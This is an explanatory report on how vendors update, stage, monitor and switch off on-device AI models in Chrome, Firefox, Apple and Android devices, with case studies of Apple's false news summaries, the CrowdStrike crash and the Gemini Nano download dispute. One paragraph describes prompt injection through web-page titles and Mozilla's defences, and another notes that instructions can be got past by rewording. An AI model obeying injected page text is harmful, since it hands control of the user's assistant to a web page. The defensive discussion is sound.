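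Chrome's summariser doesn't seem to have an equivalent, at least in the public code. The prompt isn't in Chromium, so a computer that has never received the configuration would have no instructions to give the model.

### Prompts from app developers

App developers can also remotely change how a vendor's model responds in their apps if they keep their prompts on their own servers, as Apple suggests. For example, a recipe app that fetches its prompt from the developer's server each time it opens could start requesting shorter answers from Apple's on-device model the same day the developer edits the prompt, without any action by Apple.

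An app's AI-generated answers on an iPhone can change because Apple updated the model or because the app's developer edited the prompt, and the user would have trouble telling which. The developer's edits affect only that app, and Apple still controls the weights and the built-in guardrails. But Apple can't test the model with a prompt that the developer hasn't written yet.

Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, offers a ready-made service that lets developers test different prompts on different groups of users and then gradually send the best one to everyone. Firebase's guide to the service is mainly about hosted models, but an app could use the same method to send prompts to a local one. Two people with the same phone, app and model could then get different answers because the developer had put them in different test groups.

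### What these changes can and can't fix

Remote settings let vendors correct faults quickly. Firefox checks for new records daily, so most browsers in regular use should have a new prompt within about a day of its approval. Changing code takes longer. Mozilla's *Move real time context prompts to remote settings* moved a prompt out of Firefox's code so that developers could revise it more easily and adapt it to each model. They had to withdraw the change three times because it failed automated tests, and it reached users with Firefox 149. After that, they could edit the prompt without releasing a new version of the browser.

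A badly worded prompt can spread just as fast as a good one. Mozilla's second reviewer may catch an obvious mistake, but reading a prompt is a poor way to predict what a model will do with it. A vendor needs to run a new prompt on many examples, much as app developers do when the model changes.

A vendor can also block a whole class of output, for example by lowering a safety threshold, although this can block a lot of harmless text too. Suppose a feature writes 10,000 summaries a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 9 harmful summaries and about 100 harmless ones. That may be acceptable for a few days while the vendor trains a better model, but it would annoy people if it were permanent.

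New instructions can't give a model an ability it lacks. Mozilla can instruct Qwen to search for the weather because Smart Window has a search tool, but the same instruction would do nothing for a local model without one. A prompt can supply a few missing facts or examples, up to the token limit. If a small model often mixes up the people in a long article, an instruction to be careful may help a little, but the vendor will probably need better weights or an adapter.

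A prompt or filter also can't reliably remove what the weights contain. A model that has learned to write insults can still write them after a vendor adds an instruction not to, and someone may find wording that gets past the instruction. Chrome has an internal page where users can load Gemini Nano and type their own prompts, as Island's engineer did, and the summarising prompt doesn't apply there.

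Mozilla's developers acknowledge a similar limit in their defence against prompt injection, in which a web page contains text meant to take control of the assistant. Firefox shortens page titles and labels them as untrusted, and Mozilla has added instructions about untrusted text to its prompts. In a code comment, the developers write that shorter titles "limit (but do not remove)" a title's ability to carry an attack. Changes to this code need a security review. Mozilla can edit the prompts without changing the code, so a careless edit could weaken the defence.

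### What outsiders can see

Firefox is much easier to inspect. Mozilla's *AI Window Prompts* shows each Smart Window prompt with its model, version and settings, and anyone can download a whole collection from a public address. The live collection replaces old versions, but Mozilla regularly saves packaged copies in Firefox's source code. A researcher can compare two of these copies to see which sentences changed, though not necessarily why, and could miss a version that was published and replaced between them.

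In Chrome, a technically skilled user can decode the configuration on their own computer. An internal page lists the items that the Optimization Guide has downloaded, with their version numbers and locations. Island's engineer had 13 items. The language detector's version number is 1679317318, which corresponds to 20 March 2023 if it is a Unix timestamp (the number of seconds since the start of 1970). If other items use the same numbering, a user could tell when Google prepared a new configuration.

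| | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompts | Public list for Smart Window; source code for the default link preview prompt | File on the user's computer, readable after decoding |
| Safety filters | Public word lists, in an encoding that is easy to reverse | Public format; the values come in a download |
| Earlier versions | Periodic copies in the source code's history | Only copies that someone has saved |
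| What other users receive | Targeting rules in the public records | Apparently no public list |
| Program that runs the model | Public code for local models; hosted models run out of sight | Closed-source core |

Firefox's records show the prompt the browser sends to a hosted model, but not whether the server adds instructions or changes the model without changing its name. Chrome keeps both the prompt and the weights on the user's disk, so the user can copy them and test them together. But one user's file doesn't show what Google sent to anyone else, so a researcher would have to collect files from many computers to find out whether they all had the same prompt.

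## Feature flags, staged rollouts and remote shutdown

Chrome contains code for features that many of its users have never seen, each controlled by a feature flag. Google uses its flag system, known publicly as Chrome Variations and internally as Finch, to try features on a small share of devices and to shut them down if something goes wrong.

### How Finch sorts devices into groups

According to Google's *Understand Chrome Variations*, Chrome requests a configuration file called the variations seed from a dedicated server each time it starts and every 30 minutes after that. The request includes the browser's version and the operating system. Chromium's source code shows that Chrome checks the seed's signature with a public key built into the browser and saves the file. The new settings take effect when the user next restarts the browser.

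Each seed covers all platforms and release channels, so the browser must work out which parts apply to it. Google can limit a trial to certain countries, languages, browser versions, processor types or hardware models, or to company-managed machines. In Chromium's code, the browser checks these conditions, then uses a random value stored on the device to choose its group.

Suppose Google wants to try a new summarising feature on 1% of devices. Each browser could combine its random value with the trial's name to get a number between 0 and 1, and turn the feature on if the number is below 0.01. If Google later raised the share to 10%, browsers with numbers between 0.01 and 0.1 would join, and the first group would keep the feature. Including the trial's name prevents the same 1% of browsers from being picked first in every trial.

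After a launch, Google sometimes withholds the new feature from 1% of users or fewer. It did this with a new photo picker, which at first greatly increased the number of images people shared on the web. A two-week trial would not have shown that the difference between users with and without the picker shrank considerably over six months, partly because websites had changed their own code to suit it.

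Outsiders can see only some details of Chrome's trials. Chromium has published sample seeds, simplified so that each trial has one group. Users can find their own browser's groups at chrome://version, but the groups are listed as codes, and Google suggests sending the list to a Chrome engineer to decode.

A bad seed could stop Chrome from starting, and then Chrome couldn't fetch a better one. Each change to the seed therefore triggers automated tests, according to Chromium, and the browser keeps an older seed that worked. The code in Chromium's *safe_seed_manager.h* has Chrome return to the older seed after three crashes in a row and start with no seed after four, which resets every feature to its default in the code.

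### Flags, defaults and the reach of a kill switch

Google can turn a feature on for everyone by changing its default in the code, or leave the default off and turn the feature on through Finch. Either way, it can later send a flag that turns the feature off. Google calls this flag a kill switch if the feature was on by default.

Whether Google turns a feature on in the code or through Finch matters for machines that Finch can't reach, such as those of companies whose policy blocks it. These machines get a feature that is on in the code but never receive the kill switch, and they never get features that Google turns on through Finch. Google's *What is a Chrome Finch experiment?* (2025) recommends Finch for risky features, because Google can then disable them "for absolutely all users in case of emergency".

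A laptop that goes offline keeps its saved seed, so the feature stays on until the laptop reconnects and Chrome restarts. However, Chromium's code ignores a seed that is too old, so a feature that Finch turned on eventually goes off by itself. The code records the ages of accepted seeds on a scale that ends at 30 days, which suggests a limit of about a month.

A kill switch also expires. If a laptop received one and then stayed offline for months, the code's default would apply again and the faulty feature would come back. The same could happen if Chrome crashed four times in a row and started without a seed.

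| Device | Finch turned the feature on, and Google withdraws it | The feature is on in the code, and Google sends a kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| Online and accepts flags | Off after a restart | Off after a restart |
| Policy blocks flags | Never had the feature | Stays on |
| Offline since before the change | On until it reconnects or the seed expires | On until it reconnects |
| Got the change, then offline until the seed expires | Stays off | Comes back on |

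Suppose a feature is on in the code of a million devices. A policy blocks flags on 5% of them, and 10% of the rest stay offline for the week after Google sends a kill switch. The share that receives it is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855,

or 85.5%. Of the 145,000 devices it misses, 95,000 will get it when they reconnect, and 50,000 won't get it at all. If Google had used Finch to turn the feature on, only the 95,000 offline devices would still have it at the end of the week. These figures also assume that everyone restarts Chrome. If a fifth of the people whose browsers receive the kill switch leave them running all week, the feature is off on only 68.4% of devices.

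Companies can reduce this gap without accepting every trial by having administrators choose a Google setting that allows only critical fixes, including emergency rollbacks. Google advises against blocking Finch completely.

Chromium's rules require a flag for nearly every new feature, and for even a one-line change if it could affect stability. Developers should remove a new flag one or two major versions after launch, so the kill switch is temporary. After that, Google would generally need to release a new version of the browser to turn the feature off.

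The Chromium project discourages gradual rollouts for functions that websites call, because a site that breaks for only some visitors is hard to debug. It recommends turning these functions on by default in test versions and then for everyone, and keeping a kill switch ready. If Google followed this advice for the Prompt API, the API has a kill switch, but it wouldn't reach machines that block Finch.

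Files from the component updater don't need a flag, on the grounds that "if we ship a bad component we can update to a fixed one". Gemini Nano's weights and prompts arrive this way. Google can therefore respond to a faulty model by replacing it, or by using a flag to turn off the features that call it, which may leave 4 GB of weights on the disk. (A flag can also start the model's download.)

Other companies that build browsers from Chromium can run their own flag servers. Firefox can also change features without a new version number, though users can turn this off, according to TechTarget's *Google Chrome experiment crashes in RDS. What can we learn?*.

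### What a vendor can see of a local model

To turn off a failing feature, a vendor first has to know that it is failing. Staff can search a hosted model's prompts and answers on the vendor's servers for errors and abuse, but with a local model the vendor may receive little more than counts and crash reports.

Chrome sends usage statistics to Google if the user's setting allows it. These can include memory use, page loading times and how often people use a feature, and Google compares them between trial groups. Chromium's code also records the age of the seed, whether a policy restricts Finch, and whether Chrome has fallen back to an older seed. Google can use these records to estimate how many devices a kill switch will miss. The estimate may be too low, because a company that blocks Finch may also turn off statistics.

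Vendors can learn from a crash report that the inference runtime fails with a particular graphics driver, but not that a summary named the wrong person, because that kind of error doesn't cause a crash.

A vendor needs quality logs to find that kind of error. These are records of prompts and answers, sometimes with the user's rating. They can contain private messages, which is a good reason to make them optional. By default, Chrome lets Google use consumers' data to improve its models, but this setting covers a whole group of AI features, so it doesn't show that Google collects what people type into Gemini Nano.

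According to Google, AICore on Android isolates each request and has no direct internet access. Its traffic, including model downloads, goes through Private Compute Services, a separate open-source app, so researchers can read the code that handles it. Only a short list of system packages can connect to AICore, and Google can change that list only with a full Android update.

This protects users, but Google then has to rely on other people to notice many mistakes. Suppose phones write a million summaries a day and one in 10,000, or 100 a day, contains a serious error. If one in 1,000 of the people affected notices and reports the error, the vendor gets one report every ten days, which may be too few to show a pattern.

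Misuse of a model that runs on the user's device is hard to notice. The provider of a hosted model can see that one account has requested thousands of scam messages, and close the account. Google's AICore runs its safety checks on the phone. They may block a request, but if the phone keeps no record, Google can't see how many wordings someone tried before one worked.

A vendor could count blocked requests without collecting their text. If the count tripled after an update, the new filter would probably be too strict, though the count wouldn't show which requests had been harmless. This loss of oversight seems worth accepting for personal messages, but the vendor then needs to test much more before a release.

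### Apple's false news alerts

In December 2024, some iPhone users received a notification with the BBC's logo that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended* shows that the BBC's headline was about an angry outburst outside a court. Apple's software had condensed the headline and two other stories, about Syria and South Korea, into a single alert.

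The summaries came from a model on the phone. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, understood it to be Apple's own 3-billion-parameter model. The feature had also turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, into "Netanyahu arrested".

Two more false alerts appeared under the BBC's logo, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). Before the final of the world darts championship had started, one alert said Luke Littler had won it. The other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

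In each case the software worked as Apple had designed it, so crash reports would have looked normal. The public complaints came from journalists and publishers, who knew the original headlines. Most readers saw only the summary and had no reason to doubt it.

The BBC complained in December, but Apple didn't respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple first promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Press groups objected that a label wouldn't make the headlines true. In mid-January, Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3.

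The public release followed on 27 January (MacRumors, *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements*, 2025), about six weeks after the BBC's complaint. Other apps kept their summaries, now in italics, and the model stayed on the phone.

Apple withdrew the feature through an operating system update, which is slower than a flag and only works once people install it. Anyone who stayed on iOS 18.2 could keep receiving false headlines unless they turned the summaries off. Either Apple had no remote switch or it chose not to use one. A switch could have stopped most of the summaries within a day or so, while Apple prepared the update.

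Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, said Apple shouldn't bring the feature back until there was no risk of inaccurate headlines. No vendor could have met that condition. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that companies had no systematic way to guarantee that a model wouldn't make things up.

Apple restored notification summaries for news apps in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, and later in the public release. Apple said it had improved the summaries, and users could turn them on separately for each category of app, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). People who turned them on for news saw a red warning that summaries might change a headline's meaning, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reported. They could also report a bad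 summary, which gave Apple some of the evidence it doesn't get automatically from a model on the phone.

### The CrowdStrike crash

CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a security program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small configuration file that triggered such an error and crashed computers around the world.

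The file, number 291, contained rules for spotting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), each rule could give a pattern for 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody had noticed the mismatch because every earlier rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

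One of the new rules had a specific pattern in the 21st field, so the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

Several checks had missed the mismatch. The program that validated new rules was written as if the sensor would supply 21 values. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the last field, and a stress test in March used a rule that would match any value. CrowdStrike had also released four rules of this type in March and April without trouble, and took this as evidence that new ones were safe.

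CrowdStrike used a staged rollout for new versions of its sensor, including the AI models in it. Each version went first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a separate channel for detection rules, which CrowdStrike designed for speed and classed as configuration data, not code. A rule file went to all customers at once, including those who had stayed on an older sensor version as a precaution.

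CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Windows computers that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were all Macs and Linux machines. More than 8 million Windows systems had started crashing and rebooting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that crashed before they could download the correction, so administrators often had to delete the file by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of the sensors were online again.

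If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines first and stopped there, it would have crashed about 80,000 computers instead of 8 million. Even a handful of test machines would probably have revealed the fault, since machines crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity.

CrowdStrike has since made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests that put a specific pattern in every field. It also releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

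Makers of on-device AI could easily repeat this mistake by testing a new prompt or sampling setting less thoroughly than new weights. An unexpected value could make the inference runtime fail on every device at once. Chrome returns to an older seed after three crashes, which is a good defence because it works without the server, but it covers only the flags.

### Chrome's blank tabs in 2019

In November 2019, a change to Chrome caused an outage even though Google had tried it on a small group first. The change, a feature called WebContents Occlusion, saved computing power by suspending tabs when another window covered them.

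It went wrong on shared business servers, where many employees run their desktops on one machine through software such as Citrix. When one person locked their screen, Chrome apparently treated everyone's windows as covered. All the Chrome users on the server got a blank screen until any one of them unlocked their session. The steps to reproduce the fault are in a bug report that Opus 2, a legal software company, copied to its support pages.

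The feature had been on in Chrome's beta edition for about five months. An engineer quoted in Gulf News' *Why Google apologised to Chrome users* said Google then turned it on for about 1% of users of Chrome 77 and 78 and received no reports of problems in a month. Google launched it more widely on the morning of Tuesday 12 November and withdrew it late on Thursday. Users had to restart Chrome to get the fix.

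About 300 employees at one company lost two full working days, according to Tech Monitor. An administrator at a medical organisation with 4,000 simultaneous users called such trials a clinical risk. Gadgets 360 reported that a school district near Albany, New York, told Google it controlled its Chrome versions specifically to avoid surprises like this.

Companies that had turned off automatic updates still got the feature, because Google had changed a flag without changing the version number. TechTarget found that administrators could turn this flag off once they knew about it, but at the time they couldn't refuse all such changes across an organisation. The engineer, David Bienvenu, didn't know whether an opt-out was possible. The policy that Google now offers would have allowed one.

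### What small trials miss

A 1% trial of a browser as popular as Chrome includes many people, so some of them were probably using shared servers. The more likely problem for Google was that the fault looked different, and much less serious, when only a few people had the feature.

Take a server with 30 users, each of whose browsers joins the trial independently with a probability of 1%. The chance that nobody on the server has the feature is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The chance that exactly one person has it is

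30 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.22.

That leaves less than a 4% chance that two or more people are in the trial. In most of the affected offices, one person would sometimes see a tab go blank, and the page would come back when a colleague unlocked a screen. The help desk might never connect the two events. At full rollout, all 30 people saw blank tabs at the same time.

Automatic statistics may not have revealed the problem either. A blank tab isn't a crash, and the feature was meant to reduce computing power by suspending tabs, so the broken machines could have looked like a success on a chart of resource use.

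Averages hide faults of this kind even when people do report them. Suppose a trial has 100,000 devices, and 2% of them normally report some problem in a month. That makes 2,000 reports, and chance alone moves the total up or down by about

√(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44.

If 50 of the devices are on shared servers and the new feature breaks all of them, the total number of reports rises from about 2,000 to about 2,049, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary month. Among those 50 devices, reports rise from about one to 50. A vendor that looks at each type of machine separately would see the fault immediately, but it has to think of the right types in advance.

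Vendors could group users of on-device models by graphics chip, language and model size. Microsoft makes separate Phi Silica packages for chips from three makers, so a fault may affect only one package. A new prompt could work well in English and badly in Portuguese, but if Portuguese speakers made up 2% of a trial, the average rating would hardly change. Finch lets Google limit a trial to one language or kind of hardware, so Google could run a separate trial for each.

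A vendor could also turn a feature on for everyone in one office instead of for scattered individuals. In 2019, a trial on ten whole Citrix servers would probably have exposed the fault on the first day. The vendor would have needed the consent of ten companies, and their administrators would have known what to look for.

Some machines never take part in trials because their administrators block Finch. When a trial goes well, Google turns the feature on in the code, and these machines get it with their next version of Chrome. They are often business computers with unusual software, where new faults are especially likely, and Google can't use a kill switch to turn the feature off on them.

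## What users and administrators can refuse

Companies can block Chrome's flags by policy, but most people have no administrator and have never set a policy. Their options became a subject of public argument in May 2026, when Alexander Hanff, a privacy researcher who writes the blog That Privacy Guy, reported that Chrome had put the 4 GB Gemini Nano model on his computer without his permission.

### What Hanff's test showed

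On 23 April 2026, Hanff created a new Chrome profile (the folder where the browser keeps one user's data) for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. A program opened each page, waited five minutes without clicking or typing, and closed Chrome before opening the next site. On 29 April, during a clean-up, he noticed 4 GB of model files in the profile.

He found four kinds of evidence on the machine:

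- The log of file changes that macOS keeps, which Chrome can't edit, shows Chrome creating the model's folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April and moving the finished weights into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later.
- Chrome's own record for the profile lists the same model version. It also gives the computer a performance rating and notes 36,864 MB of graphics memory, so Chrome had examined the hardware.
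- Chrome's list of active flags includes one for downloading the model in the background and one for showing the on-device AI settings.
- The logs of Google's updater show a small control file for the model arriving on 20 April, before the profile existed.

This is strong evidence that Chrome installed the model on a profile that no person had ever used. (Hanff's post calls the day a Tuesday. It was a Friday, but the timestamps don't depend on that.)

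The evidence doesn't show what started the download. A website can normally start it only after a click or key press, and this profile never received one. Google documents one exception, a call to availability() "shortly after" a new profile starts up. One of the audited sites may have made that call. In October, Hanff (2026) reported that around 30% of 100 leading English-language sites were using Chrome's AI functions to identify devices, for Google advertising, or both. If the share was already that high in April, the chance that none of ten randomly chosen sites used them this way was 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But the profile was a day old by then, and Google doesn't define "shortly".

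The name of the background download flag suggests that Google was simply sending the model to every eligible computer. Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* describes the download as working this way at the time. Google gave the news site Ars Technica a less precise account, which a forum thread called *Chrome browser installs 4GB AI model w/o consent?* repeats. In that account, the download depended on factors including the computer's hardware, account features, and whether the person had visited a site that uses the model.

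One profile also can't show how many people received the file. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* found it on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. It appeared on the reporter's own laptop shortly after an update to Chrome 148. heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* couldn't find it on any of its test systems. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Google Chrome silently install a 4GB AI model on users' devices?* rates the claim "mostly true", partly because many computers never got the model.

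Hanff's estimate of the climate impact also depends on the number of devices, which Google doesn't publish. He calculates 0.06 kg of CO₂ equivalent per download and multiplies by 500 million devices to get 30,000 tonnes. That total could be several times too high or too low. heise online compares the download to streaming one film.

Nothing in the logs suggests that the model read anyone's text or sent any to Google. The complaint is about the installation itself.

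### Deleting the file yourself

When the Engadget reporter deleted the model's folder, the weights came back several minutes later. Google's statement that Chrome waits for a new create() call applies only to deletions by Chrome itself. If a person drags the folder to the trash, the feature stays on, and Chrome may replace the missing files. Google's help page now warns that removing the files by hand doesn't prevent future downloads, as Android Authority reported in August.

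Replacing a missing model file makes sense if a disk error destroyed it, but it also means that users who want the space back can't refuse the model just by deleting the file.

In response to the reports, Google pointed to a switch called "On-device AI" in Chrome's settings, which it had begun rolling out in February. Google told Engadget that once a user turns it off, "the model will no longer download or update". Engadget noted that Hanff had missed this option. Staff at the fact-checking site Snopes turned the switch off and found that the model stayed off their machines, according to Particle.news' *Chrome Is Downloading a 4GB On-Device AI Model to Some PCs*. But heise online couldn't find the switch on its test machines.

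In a second post, That Privacy Guy answered that the law requires people to opt in, and that Chrome had shown the setting only after storing the model. The flags don't quite prove that order, because they show that one trial controlled both the download and the setting, so the two may have become active together. But Chrome didn't tell users about either, so those who didn't know about the download had no reason to look for a way to stop it.

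Google advises website developers to tell visitors how long the first download may take. But when Chrome starts the download on its own, there may be no website to give that notice.

### The ePrivacy argument

Hanff's main legal argument comes from Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the 2002 EU law behind cookie banners. The article prohibits storing information on a person's device, or reading information already there, without consent. An exception applies when the storage is strictly necessary to provide an online service the person explicitly requested.

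He argues that a weights file is information, that a laptop is equipment the law protects, and that nobody consented. He also argues that the exception doesn't apply, because the user hadn't requested an AI feature and Chrome works without one.

Article 5(3) applies even though the weights contain nothing about the user. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held in Planet49, a case about cookies, that the article covers information of any kind and that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. DigiconAsia reports that the European Data Protection Board's October 2024 guidelines extend the rule to software, including AI models. Hanff also accuses Google of breaking the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, but that argument depends on showing that Chrome processed personal data.

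Google's best defence for installing the model without asking is probably scam detection. People expect a browser to protect them from dangerous pages, and the model has to be installed beforehand because a 4 GB download is too slow to start when a suspicious page appears. Google could add that the model is one of many components that Chrome keeps up to date. Chrome also didn't ask before installing the list of revoked certificates that arrived with the weights, and few people would want a consent box for that.

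DigiconAsia reports that Google also relies on its terms of service, which allow automatic component updates. After Planet49, accepting general terms looks like weak evidence of consent, since it is even less specific than leaving a box ticked.

It is also hard to argue that scam detection makes the model "strictly necessary", because Google doesn't install the model on slower computers and Chrome deletes it when disk space runs low. Chrome evidently can work without it. Google's position seems strong when a person clicks a "Summarise" button on a website that then needs the model, because that person has asked for the service. It seems weak for a profile that nobody has used. Hanff proposes either a message with buttons to allow or skip the download, or a download that starts only when someone first uses an AI feature.

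No regulator seems to have ruled on the matter. DigiconAsia found no formal action, and Hanff's blog, That Privacy Guy, listed no ruling on Chrome as of late November 2026. In April he filed a similar complaint in Malta, where he lives, about files that Anthropic's Claude Desktop app adds to other companies' browsers. By his account, Malta's data protection commissioner replied that the ePrivacy Directive doesn't protect Maltese citizens against technology companies established elsewhere. Hanff says that position breaches EU law. If the commissioner took the same view of Google, whose European headquarters are in Ireland, Hanff would have to complain in another country.

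Regulators have enforced the rule outside websites. In October 2026 the French authority fined two companies in a retail group a total of €7 million over a tracker in their mobile app, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. The tracker collected data about people, which a weights file doesn't do. The fine came more than two years after the authority inspected the app in March 2024, so a decision about Chrome could also take years.

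Google may change the download before then. Windows Report found a proposed change to Chromium that would let Chrome wait for a "high-engagement signal", some sign that the person uses AI features, before downloading the model in the background. The proposal was still under review and left the old automatic route in the code. Google's documentation, last updated on 12 November 2026, describes the create() and availability() triggers but no such signal.

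### Settings and policies in Chrome and Edge

Turning off Chrome's "On-device AI" switch deletes the model and disables the features that need it. Chrome can download the model again if the user turns the switch back on, according to the Windows forum guide *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome*.

The switch doesn't turn off all AI in Chrome. On a support page quoted by Thurrott, Google warns that features that don't use an on-device generative model may keep running. One is AI Mode, which has a button in the address bar and sends queries to Google's servers. The switch may not remove every local model either. It deletes the folder that holds Gemini Nano, but in Hanff's test Chrome also registered four smaller models in another folder.

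The switch is also all or nothing. Once the model is installed, any website with a secure connection can run it without asking the user or showing that it is in use, according to *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security company TrendAI. People who like Chrome's scam detection but don't want news sites running a model on their laptop can't use the switch to keep one and block the other.

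Administrators can block Chrome's local model, and delete any installed copy, with the policy GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings. Another policy, GenAiDefaultSettings, sets the default for a list of AI features that includes writing help, tab organisation and history search. Google maintains that list, so the policy covers a new feature only if Google adds it.

Microsoft Edge has a local-model policy with the same name. *Settings for GenAI local foundational model* states that a value of 1 blocks the download and deletes any existing copy, without a restart. If nobody sets the policy, Edge downloads the model automatically. The policy works on Windows, macOS and Android, but not on iPhones. According to Windows Central, individuals with Windows 11 Pro can also use it, but they have to edit Group Policy or the Windows registry.

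### Firefox's two choices

In February 2026, Mozilla added a page of AI controls to Firefox 148. The main switch blocks Firefox's generative AI features, including future ones, and stops the pop-ups that promote them. The user can then allow individual features, such as translation. Blocking a feature that runs on the device should also remove the model it downloaded. Mozilla designed the user's choices to last through updates.

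Of the controls compared here, only Mozilla's generative AI block comes with an explicit promise to cover future features. Mozilla still has to decide what counts as generative AI, so the block might not cover, for instance, a small model that ranks search suggestions.

A separate setting determines whether Mozilla can change features remotely between releases. A user could block AI and still accept these changes, which might include a fix for a crash, or keep the AI features but refuse to let Mozilla switch them on or off between releases. Refusing remote changes probably doesn't stop new prompts and word lists, because Firefox receives them through Remote Settings, which also delivers security data.

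### Windows, Android and Apple devices

Operating systems offer less choice. In August 2026 Notebookcheck counted nine AI components in Windows 11 and found that users could delete only one. Pausing Windows Update delays new versions of the other eight, but it delays all unrelated updates too.

AICore is an Android system app. Android generally lets people remove a system app's updates and, if the manufacturer allows it, disable the app. Disabling AICore would cut off every app that uses Gemini Nano through it, so a person couldn't use this method to refuse the model for just one app.

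Users can turn off Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features, with a main switch. Doing so frees about 7 GB, according to OSXDaily's *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model* (2026). But in early 2025, some people found that a new version of iOS or macOS had turned Apple Intelligence back on. Companies can also block individual features, such as Apple's writing tools, through their device management software.

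| Means of refusal | Removes the files | Stops new downloads | Survives updates | Covers unreleased features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome: delete the folder | Yes | No, the model can return within minutes | No | No |
| Chrome: "On-device AI" switch | Yes, for Gemini Nano | Yes | Meant to | If they need the same model |
| Chrome and Edge: local-model policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the browser supports the policy | If they need the same model |
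| Firefox: block AI features | Should do | Yes | Meant to | Yes, if Mozilla classes them as generative AI |
| Firefox: refuse remote changes | No | No | Meant to | Only delays them until a new release |
| Windows: uninstall a model | Yes, where Windows offers it | Uncertain | Uncertain | No |
| Android: disable AICore | Not necessarily | While disabled | Uncertain | If they need AICore |
| Apple: turn off Apple Intelligence | Yes, about 7 GB | While off | Not always | If Apple puts them under the same switch |

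None of these options lets a person keep the current model and refuse the next one. Someone who likes the current summaries must accept the new model or give up the feature.

### What refusing all updates costs

People who can't find the right switch may be tempted to block all updates. Chrome 148, released during the dispute, fixed 127 security vulnerabilities, according to heise online. Anyone who stayed on Chrome 147 to avoid a 4 GB file would still have had those vulnerabilities. The risk also grows after a release, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the vendor fixed.

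Administrators have an intermediate option in Chrome, the ComponentUpdatesEnabled policy. STIG Viewer's entry on the local-model policy notes that turning off component updates also prevents the model from downloading. Google exempts some components critical for security, such as lists of revoked certificates. But the policy stops updates to others, including Widevine, the module that plays copy-protected video, so a flaw there could go unfixed. The local-model policy is a better choice for someone who only wants to avoid Gemini Nano.

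Even that reduces security, because Chrome loses the scam detection that uses the model. A company that already filters dangerous websites on its own network may not miss it, but for a person who often gets fraudulent messages, the protection could be worth 4 GB of storage.

On Apple devices, administrators can delay a system update by up to 90 days, but this delays the security fixes as well as the new model. They can install the update and turn the AI features off, but they can't install the fixes and keep using the old model. Vendors that deliver models separately, as Google does in Chrome, make it much easier to refuse a new model without also refusing security fixes.

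### Who controls the refusal setting

A refusal setting is part of the vendor's software, and the vendor can change it through the same update channel. Google used a flag to decide who saw the "On-device AI" switch, and has since moved the switch and reworded its description. A company policy works only because Chrome reads and applies it. A later version could have a bug that makes Chrome ignore the policy, or Google could control a new model with a different policy that the company hasn't set.

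Google has good reasons not to weaken these controls on purpose, since large customers depend on them and the STIG Viewer checklist for US defence systems requires the block. Mistakes are more likely, so it makes sense to check for the model itself as well as the setting. After a Chrome update, an administrator can run a script that looks for the OptGuideOnDeviceModel folder on every machine and reports any machine where the folder contains a weights file.

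A firewall can block a download without relying on the browser, but it has to block servers, and Google uses the same servers for many purposes. The control file in Hanff's logs came from a general Google download server. A company that blocked that server to keep out the model could also block security updates for Chrome.

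## Model copies that the vendor can no longer update

Someone who wants to keep one version of a model can download an open-weight model and run it with a separate program. This protects the owner from unwanted changes, but the publisher also can't repair a fault in the file or take it back.

### How Ollama fetches a model

Ollama is a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's computer. The command "ollama pull llama3.2" downloads one of Meta's Llama models from Ollama's online library. The program first fetches a manifest, which lists the files that make up the model. Ollama's *manifest* (2025) sets out a format with separate entries for the configuration, the prompt template, the weights, the tokenizer and the licence. Each entry gives the file's size and its digest, which is a hash of the contents. Ollama saves each file under its digest, so two models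 that share a file need only one copy of it.

A name such as llama3.2 is a tag, which the library can later attach to a different manifest, whereas a digest always refers to the same file. Docker, whose software for packaging programs also uses both, calls a digest an "immutable identifier" and tells users to pull a tag again to get the latest version.

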